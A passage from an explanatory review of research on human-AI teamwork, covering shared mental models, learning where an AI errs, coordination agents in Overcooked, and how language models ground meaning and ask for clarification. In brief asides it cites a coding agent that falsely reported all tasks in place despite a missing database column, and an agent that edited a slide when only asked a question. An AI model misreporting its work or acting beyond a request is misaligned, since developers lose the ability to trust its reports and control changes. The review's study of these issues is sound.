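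Even the strong link between transactive memory and process may partly result from how transactive memory is measured. Many studies use a questionnaire by Kyle Lewis that asks members about their specialization, the credibility of one another's knowledge, and their coordination. People who say their team is well coordinated will tend to score well on a measure of teamwork. In the 2010 data, broad measures of this kind correlated with process at 0.68, while measures of specialization alone correlated at 0.55. The overlap may therefore inflate the result, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

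### Do shared models cause good teamwork?

None of these correlations shows that making members' models more alike would improve a team. People who work well together talk and plan more, which may lead them to see the job the same way. The influence could easily run in both directions. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus said they did not address causation, and Niler and colleagues still called it an open question in 2021.

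The 2010 analysis found almost the same correlation with performance in experiments (0.35) as in other studies (0.36). The experimental correlation is not necessarily better evidence that shared models improve performance, because an experiment can randomize something other than the models. If researchers randomly assign teams to a heavy or a light workload and then correlate model similarity with performance, the correlation is as open to other explanations as one from an ordinary workplace.

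Training studies come closer to an answer because they try to change what members know. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) found that teams whose members trained together outperformed teams whose members trained individually, and attributed the advantage to transactive memory. Niler and colleagues list other methods with evidence that they build team cognition, including joint planning, debriefs, briefings by a leader, and cross-training, in which members learn about each other's jobs.

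These studies are a good reason to train teams together, but they are weaker evidence that similar models cause the improvement, because training also changes so much else. Cross-training can teach each member more about the task, and people who train together get to know each other and may try harder. Niler and colleagues also say that researchers have studied the consequences of team cognition far more than its causes, and ask for more causal evidence on what shapes it.

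A cleaner experiment would vary whether partners' knowledge matches without varying how much each person knows. Researchers could teach half the participants one workable procedure and the other half an equally good alternative, then pair some people with a partner who learned the same procedure and others with a partner who learned the other one. If the matched pairs did better, the match would be the likely reason.

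### Is team cognition in the talk?

Cooke and colleagues think this line of research looks for team cognition in the wrong place. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), they argue that team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product, that researchers should measure it at the team level, and that it is inseparable from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction* locates cognition in the team's interactions, whereas earlier work had tied it to individual knowledge and how members divide it.

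The shared-model account treats communication as an effort that good models let a crew avoid, while Cooke and colleagues hold that the crew does its thinking by interacting. Suppose two pilots have identical knowledge of their aircraft, but one notices a warning light and fails to mention it. Their mental models would score perfectly on similarity, even though as a crew they have failed to assess the situation.

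The flight-simulator experiment of 2000 is compatible with both theories. Once the researchers accounted for how well a pair had worked together, the similarity of the partners' mental models did not help predict performance. Shared models could improve performance by improving interaction, or performance could depend on interaction and not on shared models.

The pooled data are partial evidence against Cooke and colleagues' emphasis on interaction. Adding measures of what members know (team cognition) to measures of how they work together (process and cohesion) explained a further 6.8% of the variation in performance in the 2010 analysis and 5% in the 2017 update. If only interaction mattered, the added measures should have explained nothing more. But "process" there meant broad categories such as planning, monitoring and coordination, and a detailed record of who told whom what, and when,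 might capture some of what those measures missed.

A trainer who accepts the shared-model account would teach pilots more about each other's jobs, while one who sides with Cooke and colleagues would have them practise passing information under realistic conditions. Knowledge and interaction probably shape each other, so training both ways seems sensible until researchers separate the effects.

### What could carry over to an AI partner

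Only experiments on human-AI teams can settle how much of this applies to them, but some of the findings depend less than others on both partners being human. People can anticipate what a partner will do if the partner is predictable, even if it isn't human. For example, a programmer who knows that an agent runs the tests after every edit can plan around that. People also predict each other by asking what they would do in the other's place, but this shortcut can mislead them about an AI system. A colleague who reports that 10 of 10 tasks are in place has usually checked, whereas the coding agent that reported this about work with a missing database column apparently had not checked closely enough.

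Transactive memory could carry over too, since a person can learn which jobs to give an AI system and which to keep. But human skills tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who can design a complicated database can almost certainly add a column to it, so people can guess a lot about what a colleague can do from a few observations. An AI system's strengths and weaknesses may not go together in the same way, and its partner may have to check them one at a time.

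The results on teams that work apart may be the most relevant to coding agents, because a programmer and an agent usually work through text and shared files. If written records can replace shared knowledge, similar mental models may matter less for them than for a cockpit crew. The quality of the records would then matter more, including whether the agent's reports are true.

Cohesion had a correlation of 0.40 with team cognition in the 2010 data, but it is harder to apply to human-AI teams because it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to feel attached to its team.

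The link between team cognition and performance does not seem to require long acquaintance. Niler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in teams that had worked together for hours and 0.30 in teams that had worked together for years. This is mildly encouraging for a programmer who starts a new session with an agent every morning, although the people in the short-lived teams already had long experience of working with other people.

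## What do a person and an AI system need to know about each other?

A developer working with a coding agent has to keep deciding whether to accept its work, and so needs a fair idea of which jobs it gets wrong. The agent also needs information about the developer, such as whether a question about slide 2 is also a request to change it. In the National Academies scheme, this knowledge belongs to each partner's model of its teammate.

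### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied one part of the person's model, knowing when the AI system errs. They called the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. This differs from the system's decision boundary, which separates the cases where it answers yes from those where it answers no.

Suppose a program predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure but right about everyone else. A doctor who knows this can ignore the program for those patients and follow it for the rest, even without knowing how it works.

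In practice, it is harder to learn which cases the program gets wrong, partly because the doctor and the program may have different information. The doctor may know that a patient skips their medication, while the program may have newer test results. Two patients who look the same to the doctor can differ in the program's data, and its errors will then seem random to the doctor.

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how people learn an error boundary. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be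 right. The game chose the rule for defects at random and players weren't supposed to learn it, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The player then lost more money on small blue circles, learned to override Marvin on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. The player didn't seem to realize that colour was irrelevant until after about 45 rounds.

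Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule (such as "red and square") than when they had to learn two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They scored lower when the objects had more features.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin erred only on objects covered by the rule, more players chose correctly as the game went on, even if Marvin was sometimes right about those objects. In another version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of players choosing correctly stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects earned an average of 1 cent in this version, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred on them, so players had much less reason to find the pattern.

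The study probably makes error boundaries look easier to learn than they are. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people per condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have excluded some honest players who learned slowly. Players got feedback after every choice, whereas a developer may not discover a missing database column for weeks. A coding agent's jobs also have far more than a few features, and the agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

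### When a better system makes a worse team

A person who has learned where an AI system fails can end up worse off when its maker improves it. Suppose an AI system judges whether proposed code changes are safe, and a developer makes the final decision. A fifth of the changes involve the database. The system correctly judges 60% of these and 97.5% of the other changes, which makes it 90% accurate overall. Working alone, the developer correctly judges 80% of each kind.

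If the developer accepts the system's answer on ordinary changes and uses their own judgement on database changes, the team is right 94% of the time (0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 80%), which is more often than either the developer or the system working alone.

Now the maker releases an update. The table compares it with another update that would have been equally accurate overall.

| Version | Ordinary changes | Database changes | System alone | Team with the old habit |
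|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 60% | 90% | 94% |
| Update | 92.5% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Alternative update | 97.5% | 75% | 93% | 94% |

The first update makes the system more accurate but lowers the team's accuracy. The developer now accepts more errors on ordinary changes, and gains nothing from the improvement on database changes because they ignore the system there. The system is now better than the developer at both kinds of change, so even a developer who adapted at once could reach only 93%, by accepting every answer. The team did better with the original system because the developer could help where it was weak.

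The alternative update is equally accurate, but the developer's old habit of overriding the system on database changes still works. The developer is right about those changes 80% of the time and the system 75%, so the team's accuracy stays at 94%.

A related experiment with real people, which Bansal and colleagues summarize, also found that updating to a more accurate system could hurt team performance if the new version made errors where users had learned to trust the old one. The researchers measured an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. They suggest that developers penalize new errors of this kind during training. However, a high compatibility score doesn't mean an update is harmless. The first update in the table could score as high as 95.6% (86 of the 90 cases in every 100 that the original got right)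 and still lower the team's performance by four percentage points.

A developer might take a long time to notice the improvement on database changes. Suppose they saw the original system judge 50 of these and get 30 right. If they don't know about the update and simply add new results to old ones, they will need to see about 67 more database changes before their estimate of its accuracy reaches 80%, the point at which overriding it stops being worthwhile. If one change in five is a database change, that means more than 330 changes of all kinds. They will also learn nothing from the cases they override unless they check whether the system would have been right. Telling the developer about the update, and which kinds of change it affects, would let them discard the old record immediately.

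### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Many AI systems now do very different jobs through the same chat window, so people need to know where a system fails at each job. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge the AI afresh when the task changes. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

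People's ratings of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Part of this could be because some people habitually give high ratings. But the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted people's starting ratings on the next one when the analysis left out their earlier ratings. Because the task order was random, this suggests that people's experience with the AI on one task affects how they rate it at the start of the next.

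Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, since the people who built a system that does one job well may well have made it good at others. The participants could not have known that these three accuracy levels were unrelated. Still, a developer who has watched an agent lay out web pages perfectly should be wary of bringing much of that confidence to database work.

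Within a task, people changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implied. For example, someone might believe the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it give 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. After they see one more error, their estimate should drop to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%. A typical participant's estimate would have dropped to about 67%.

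The researchers worked out how firmly people held their beliefs by asking them how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Those replies are likely to be noisy, which can make people look less responsive than they are, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than half.

People also let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they felt confident in themselves. A mistaken belief about where the AI fails can therefore affect results even if the AI hasn't changed.

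### Understanding the task or understanding the AI?

Showing a person the situation an AI system is responding to can also help them judge its advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, tested this with 90 people in a simulated Mars landing. Each participant commanded an orbiting spacecraft and, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer", decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort.

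Some participants saw only charts of the proposed path. Others first saw the conditions behind it (satellite positions, dust storms and the craft's entry angle), and some of those participants also had to answer questions about the conditions. Participants made an initial decision, saw the computer's recommendation and then made a final decision.

Before learning the computer's recommendation, people who saw the conditions typically agreed with it 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for those who didn't. The researchers used this agreement as a rough measure of shared situation awareness. Final agreement averaged about 90% whichever information people had, with no significant difference, because those who hadn't seen the conditions switched to the computer's answer more often.

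The study has a serious flaw, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. To simplify the analysis, they made the computer right every time, so agreeing with it was the same as being correct. Higher initial agreement may therefore mean that people shared the computer's understanding, or only that they had more relevant facts and made better decisions. The design also can't support the paper's claim that background information reduced over-reliance, because the computer was never wrong and people who switched to its answer were right to do so.

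A better test would have the computer give wrong answers in recognizable cases, such as landings near dust storms. Researchers could then check whether the extra information made people accept more of its right answers and reject more of its wrong ones.

### Writing down a model of the person

An AI system needs some representation of its partner, such as an explicit list of statements that a program can reason with. A rescue robot might record that a paramedic can treat burns, wants to reach a victim by the gate, believes the robot has bandages, and is close to exhaustion. It can also record each team member's role and permissions, and who may give orders.

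Rules keep the list up to date. If the robot proposes a task and the paramedic accepts, the robot records that the paramedic now has that goal and that both of them know it. If the robot runs out of bandages while the paramedic is out of earshot, it can work out that the paramedic still believes it has some and send a message. In the slide episode, a rule to treat questions as requests for answers, not as permission to make changes, could have stopped the agent from editing the document.

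People can inspect such a list. If the robot fetches the wrong supplies, an engineer can look for the false entry or missing rule that caused the mistake. But someone has to decide in advance what the list can contain, and the robot still has to work out from speech and behaviour what to put in it.

A rule that team members automatically believe each other's reports is also risky. It might suit a well-trained rescue team, but if an agent falsely claimed that 10 of 10 tasks were in place, that claim would become part of everyone's model. The list should at least record who reported each item and whether anyone has checked it.

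In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues built a computational framework for shared mental models into robots that worked with people, although only the robots shared their models.

### Learning to work with a partner

An AI system can also learn a model of its partner from data. However, game-playing systems usually train without people, by playing against or alongside copies of themselves. This method, called self-play, has produced systems that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go.

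*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play can fail in cooperative games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the system, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, the AI picks the option that will earn the team 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly. The partner makes a mistake, and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

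The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a simple program to imitate the players. They then trained one kind of agent to cook with this program and others to cook only with AI partners, either copies of themselves or a population of similar agents.

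Agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a second model that imitated human play, trained on separate games. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. The agent trained on the first human model scored higher than both other agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two kitchens.

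The failures were often simple. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it waited for its human partner to serve soup from there while the partner filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually relied on everyone moving in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model could sometimes lead and sometimes follow.

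But a poor model of the person can be worse than none. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that chose its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well with an exact model of the simulated person, but got stuck in loops with a slightly different one. *Overcooked* agents trained on the human model can get stuck too. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents Carroll and colleagues had released might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion if their human partner did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. This happened even in the simplest kitchen.

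#### Does the partner have to be human?

It isn't clear that the agents benefited from learning about people in particular. The imitation also behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, so training with it may simply have prepared the agents for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, but suggested that training one agent across many kitchens might make self-play work better with people.

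Later work has made variety look more important. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise around a kitchen. In a study of 25 people playing in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to score significantly higher than an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

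Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained a population of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and kept both skilled and unskilled versions. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them and to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. To predict this well, the agent had to learn how the kitchen worked and anticipate its partner's next move.

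In games with 73 people, an agent trained with a prediction task scored higher than five other agents, including one trained by self-play across many kitchens and one trained with the 2023 method for diverse conventions. Players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The researchers could read estimates of an AI partner's skill and next movement from the agent's internal representations, so it had formed something like a partner model without anyone programming one. Removing the prediction task lowered its scores with unfamiliar AI partners.

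None of this agent's training partners was human or an imitation of a human. So an AI system may not need a detailed model of people to work with them in a simple kitchen, as long as it can quickly recognize what kind of partner it has. None of the agents that people played with had trained on human data, so the experiment doesn't show whether such data would still be useful.

#### Who should adapt?

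People can make up for some of an AI system's failings by learning how it behaves. In the smallest *Overcooked* kitchen, some agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when a person stood in the way. People noticed this and moved aside. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this learning is one reason agents trained without human data did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. The team's score can therefore fail to reveal that an AI system has a poor model of its partner, because the person is doing extra work to compensate.

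*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023) compared arrangements in which the user, the AI system or both had a model of the other. One-way models had mixed effects on performance, while two-way models improved it. Walsh also found that an AI system could infer a user's abilities, preferences and decision-making tendencies. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) reported that incompatible models led to worse joint activity in a team of three.

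These results suggest that the person and the AI system should each have a model of the other, but either model can be inaccurate. For example, a developer may have learned to write very detailed requests because an earlier agent misread short ones. A newer agent may conclude that this developer likes to control every step, and so ask for approval more often than necessary.

### Can language models tell what a collaborator thinks?

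An *Overcooked* agent can see everything its partner does, but a language model often has to infer a person's beliefs from a conversation. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with a dataset of 2,987 actions by 25 pairs of people.

The pairs did the Map Task, a classic exercise in which a Guide has a map with a marked route and a Follower has the same map without the route. The Guide describes the route by text message and the Follower tries to draw it. Participants recorded brief comments at three points during the task, which later helped them remember what they had been thinking. Immediately after the session, they went back through their actions and chose labels for their thinking during each one. The labels described how clear they were about the team's goal, whether they thought their partner had understood, and why they acted as they did.

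The researchers gave language models a participant's profile and the session so far, including the participant's earlier labels, and asked the models to predict the next labels. The table shows how often two of the models were right. Each range covers sessions in which the Guide could see the Follower's drawing and sessions in which the Guide could not. The last column gives the average share of the most common label in the test data, with both roles combined.

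| Predicted label | GPT-5.5: Follower / Guide | Claude 4.6 Sonnet: Follower / Guide | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal | 68–72% / 35–41% | 68–75% / 45–48% | 57% |
| Partner's understanding | 70–75% / 36–37% | 71–76% / 45–51% | 65% |
| Own reasons | 59–60% / 29–32% | 55–56% / 27–30% | 42% |

The models were much better at inferring Followers' thoughts than Guides'. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Followers respond to explicit instructions, while Guides plan the route and monitor the Follower without saying much about it. A coding agent may face a similar difficulty, since the developer instructing it is more like a Guide.

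Even for Followers, the models' accuracy of 70–76% was not far above the 65% or so that would come overall from always guessing that the participant thought their partner had understood. For Guides, the models did worse than this overall baseline, although the comparison is rough because Guides may have used different labels from Followers. Repeating a participant's previous label might also work well, since people's views of a conversation often stay the same for several messages.

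Training on the dataset helped in some cases. After training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 84% on Followers' views of their partner's understanding, but only 40–47% on Guides' views. A larger model trained in the same way did worse than Qwen3-4B on Followers' views. The dataset has only 25 sessions, so these differences may partly be due to chance. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet since the test and may do better.

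Information about what people thought did little to help the models predict what those people would do. When GPT-5.5 received the participant's actual labels, its accuracy in predicting whether a Follower would next write, draw, erase or do something else rose from 56% to 58% when the Guide could see the drawing and from 59% to 61% when the Guide could not. However, the labels are quite broad. For example, knowing that someone is carrying out an agreed plan doesn't show whether they will next draw a line or send a message.

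The pairs could also feel that they understood each other without doing better. When the Guide could see the Follower's drawing live, participants more often reported that they were aligned, but the finished routes were about equally accurate, at 65% with the live view and 67% without it.

The most useful ability for an AI partner may be noticing when its human partner thinks something has gone wrong. Participants chose the label for a misunderstanding for only about 3% of actions in the test data, so a model that never predicted one would lose only about three percentage points of accuracy. A better test would report how many of these moments a model catches and how often it raises a false alarm. It would also help to have the participants' partners make the same predictions, because people may not be good at this either.

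## How do a person and an AI system come to mean the same thing by their words?

The developer who asked for pagination and got infinite scroll meant something different by the word than the agent did. People also misunderstand each other in this way, and they usually resolve it within a few sentences. The standard account of how they do so is the theory of grounding that Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in 1991.

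### How people settle on a meaning

Suppose two friends are doing a puzzle over the phone. One can see the finished pattern and the other has the pieces. The first asks for the pink piece with the spiral. The second has two of those and asks which way the spiral turns. The first says clockwise, and the second reports putting that piece in the top right corner. The first says it should go in the top left instead, and the second moves it and asks what comes next.

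In Clark and Brennan's terms, the request for the pink piece is a presentation, which the partner has to accept before it becomes part of their common ground. The partner can accept it, for example, by saying "okay", asking a relevant next question or doing what was asked. The question about the spiral is a clarification, because the second friend noticed the ambiguity before acting on it. "No, top left" is a repair, because it corrects a misunderstanding that has already happened.

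Partners move on once they meet the grounding criterion, meaning they understand each other well enough for what they are doing. Air traffic controllers and pilots need nearly perfect understanding, while two people chatting in a checkout line need very little. Partners also try to keep their joint effort low, a principle called least collaborative effort. It was less work for the two friends to start with a rough description and fix it than for the first to give the colour, pattern, direction and position in one long sentence.

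The effort also falls with practice. In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had pairs of people repeatedly describe unfamiliar figures to each other, and the descriptions got shorter. Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs found the same in 1986 with tangrams, which are figures without obvious names built from simple geometric shapes. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues repeated the experiment online in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026). Partners took turns describing one of 10 tangrams for the other to pick out, and went through the set five times. The average description fell from 20 words to 6, while accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

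In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match pictures of baskets, and one pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". The name worked for those two people, though a stranger would not know which basket it meant. Brennan and Clark called a temporary agreement of this kind a conceptual pact.

### How often do language models ask?

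Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took conversations in which one person was teaching, emotionally supporting or persuading another. They had GPT-3.5 write that first person's next message, given the conversation so far. On average, language models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see". In two of the three collections of conversations, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification.

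Training seems to be partly responsible for AI systems asking questions and acknowledging at different moments from people. Developers commonly use preference optimization, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. The more of it an open model received, the less closely the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. In the emotional support conversations, telling GPT-3.5 to ask more raised the share of its messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, but it still often asked at different moments from them.

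*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real use and reported that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification. That figure compares assistants, which clarified in 2% of their turns, with users, who clarified in 6%, but the two have different roles. In another collection, where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

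How often users had to correct their assistant is better evidence of a problem. Such repairs made up 18% of user turns with an AI system and 3% with a human assistant, although the tasks differed somewhat between the collections. The AI systems also answered more than the user had asked in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long answer can cover several interpretations of a request, so it partly replaces a clarifying question. But the user has to read more, which may well take more joint effort than answering a question would have.

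Corrections and rephrased requests also tended to follow one another. In one collection, users had a 12% chance of starting with one and a 30% chance of making another after that. This may be because one misunderstanding leads to the next, or because some requests are hard from the start.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, some of which call for a question from the model and others just an answer. The seven models they tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models answered without asking in 96% of cases where no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question in only 2% of cases where one was. A small Llama model reached 54% with help from a program that predicted trouble from the request and signalled when to ask. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because a program of the same kind had picked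 the requests for the test.

### Can a person and a model develop a shorthand?

Jones and colleagues also paired people with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with a copy of itself. The GPT-5 pairs started at 56% accuracy and reached 99%, but their descriptions barely shrank, from 58 words to 56. The human-AI pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

People mostly compared the tangrams to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and their positions. Describers reused more of a description after it had worked, except when GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person. In that case, success made no significant difference.

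In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep them very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as people's, and accuracy improved a little. But the mixed pairs were still clearly less accurate than the human pairs, so long messages were only part of the problem.

Zeng and colleagues let partners chat freely while they matched 12 baskets in each of four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets and a person matched them, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by roughly 15 points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so part of this decline was unrelated to meaning.

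Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies also got worse, with accuracy falling from 92% to 77%, which seems to contradict the tangram result. The likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick, whereas Jones and colleagues left some on. In follow-up games with reasoning on, the copies scored between 83% and 100% in every round. Zeng and colleagues still saw no sign of common ground because accuracy did not rise steadily, but pairs that start above 90% have little room to improve. Zeng and colleagues also ran each of these settings at most twice.

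Copies of one model may do well because they describe a tangram figure the same way from the beginning or find each other's descriptions easy to learn, which has little to do with grounding. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) separates conceptual pacts, which belong to one pair, from conventions, which a whole community shares. It tests for pacts by comparing real pairs of models with artificial pairs that have the same task but no history together. It found that models can succeed at tangrams without forming pacts.

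Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that partners need to see the figures in somewhat the same way before they can build on each other's descriptions. This would also explain why GPT-5.2 did badly when paired with a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, and never got above 63% in a round.

Training can teach part of the skill. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) recounts that Hua and Artzi found in 2024 that five models did not shorten their descriptions over six rounds without being told to. In 2025, Hua, Wang and Artzi trained models to do this, and the models cut their messages by up to 26%. Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded a model for being understood and for being brief, and it formed conventions with human listeners. But only the model spoke in that experiment, so the training may not have taught it to adopt a name that a person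 proposed.

### A puzzle with a shared or hidden view

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), from Microsoft Research and Harvard, turned the two friends' puzzle into a test. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 by text chat. A Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and told a Worker how to build it. The Worker could not see the target and had 24 pieces, many of them similar.

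Each pair had a Helper and a Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements, so they could reuse a good name for a piece.

Pairs reproduced the target exactly more often when the Helper could see the board (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not improve from puzzle to puzzle in either condition.

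When people work together and the Helper cannot see the board, they normally talk more. Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 used about as many words whether or not the Helper could see the board, and they made fewer clarifications and repairs when the Helper could not, even though they needed them most then. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked less over time because asking had achieved so little. In one chat log, a human Worker asked GPT-4.1 whether a piece they had placed was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece without describing the right one again. In another game, a human Helper had GPT-4.1 rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to make the same correction in the next puzzle.

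The pairs developed little common vocabulary. Most of the phrases for the pieces came only from GPT-4.1, which kept using "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when a person would soon have shortened it to "the checkerboard". The partners shared few phrases, and fewer over time. Human Helpers who could see the board became more efficient, using fewer words as they went on, but the pairs became no more accurate.

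People did most of the adapting. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, its messages included the identification numbers that its software used to move the pieces, and some people began using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers were quick to type, but people had to remember which piece each one referred to or ask for a list.

With only 10 people in each combination of role and view, the study could have missed a modest improvement. It also had no human pairs using the same chat window. But typing alone probably doesn't explain the lack of progress, because the human pairs in Zeng and colleagues' study also typed and did improve. Poelitz and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1, which newer models have replaced, and warn that other models may behave differently.

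The benefit of the shared view may hold up better than the other results, because it depends less on the model's conversational skill. A Helper who can see a wrong piece on the board can correct it even if the pair never agreed on a name for it. For a developer and a coding agent, a preview of the page might therefore prevent more trouble than an agreed definition of pagination.

### When the doubt is about what the partner meant

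The Worker with two pink spirals is unsure which piece the Helper wants. This uncertainty differs from a model's doubt about a factual answer because the Helper can resolve it with a word, while more knowledge of the world wouldn't help. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied whether models notice and mention this kind of uncertainty, and whether people make good use of it when models mention it.

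Of 554 placements by GPT-4.1 in the puzzle games, 53% were the piece the Helper had meant. When asked separately to divide probability among the available pieces, the model gave an average of 55% to the one it had placed, which is good calibration on average. The probabilities it had assigned to its choice while writing out the move averaged 97%, which is badly overconfident.

The stated beliefs did less well at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones. Given one of each, the model's belief was higher for the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

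The researchers then varied the instructions and the boards, using GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as well. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' beliefs spread over more pieces, as they should. When the researchers instead added look-alike pieces, so that a clear instruction could fit more than one piece, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty hardly changed. Their first choice often moved from the right piece to a look-alike, with nearly the same confidence.

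The models also rarely asked for clarification. With pictures of the board, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the later GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well targeted, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had placed the wrong piece and on 11% of those where the Worker had placed the right one.

#### What helps the person notice?

In the last part of the study, 210 people read recorded games from the Helper's side and said whether they would accept the Worker's latest placement. Only about 36% of the placements were right. Each person saw one of five versions:

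| What the Helper saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a description of the piece placed | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and well-aimed doubt | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and doubt based on the model's own belief | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 had often just repeated the Helper's words, and "the pink piece" fits whichever pink piece is on the board. Adding a precise description cut the acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points without reducing the acceptance of right ones. Precise descriptions would probably also help with coding agents. If the agent had reported that it had built infinite scroll, instead of calling it pagination, the developer could have spotted the mistake before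 looking for the next page.

Adding an expression of uncertainty to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones helped about as much as seeing the board. But the researchers chose those placements themselves, with an accuracy no real system could match. When they used the model's own belief to choose, 69% of the flagged placements were wrong. Since about 64% of all placements were wrong, flagging them at random would have done nearly as well. Among the right placements that were flagged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

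Even with the well-aimed version, a little under half of the placements that people accepted would still have been wrong, because so many were wrong to begin with. Unlike the Helper in a live game, these participants could not ask a question and see the answer.

### Concepts that only one partner has

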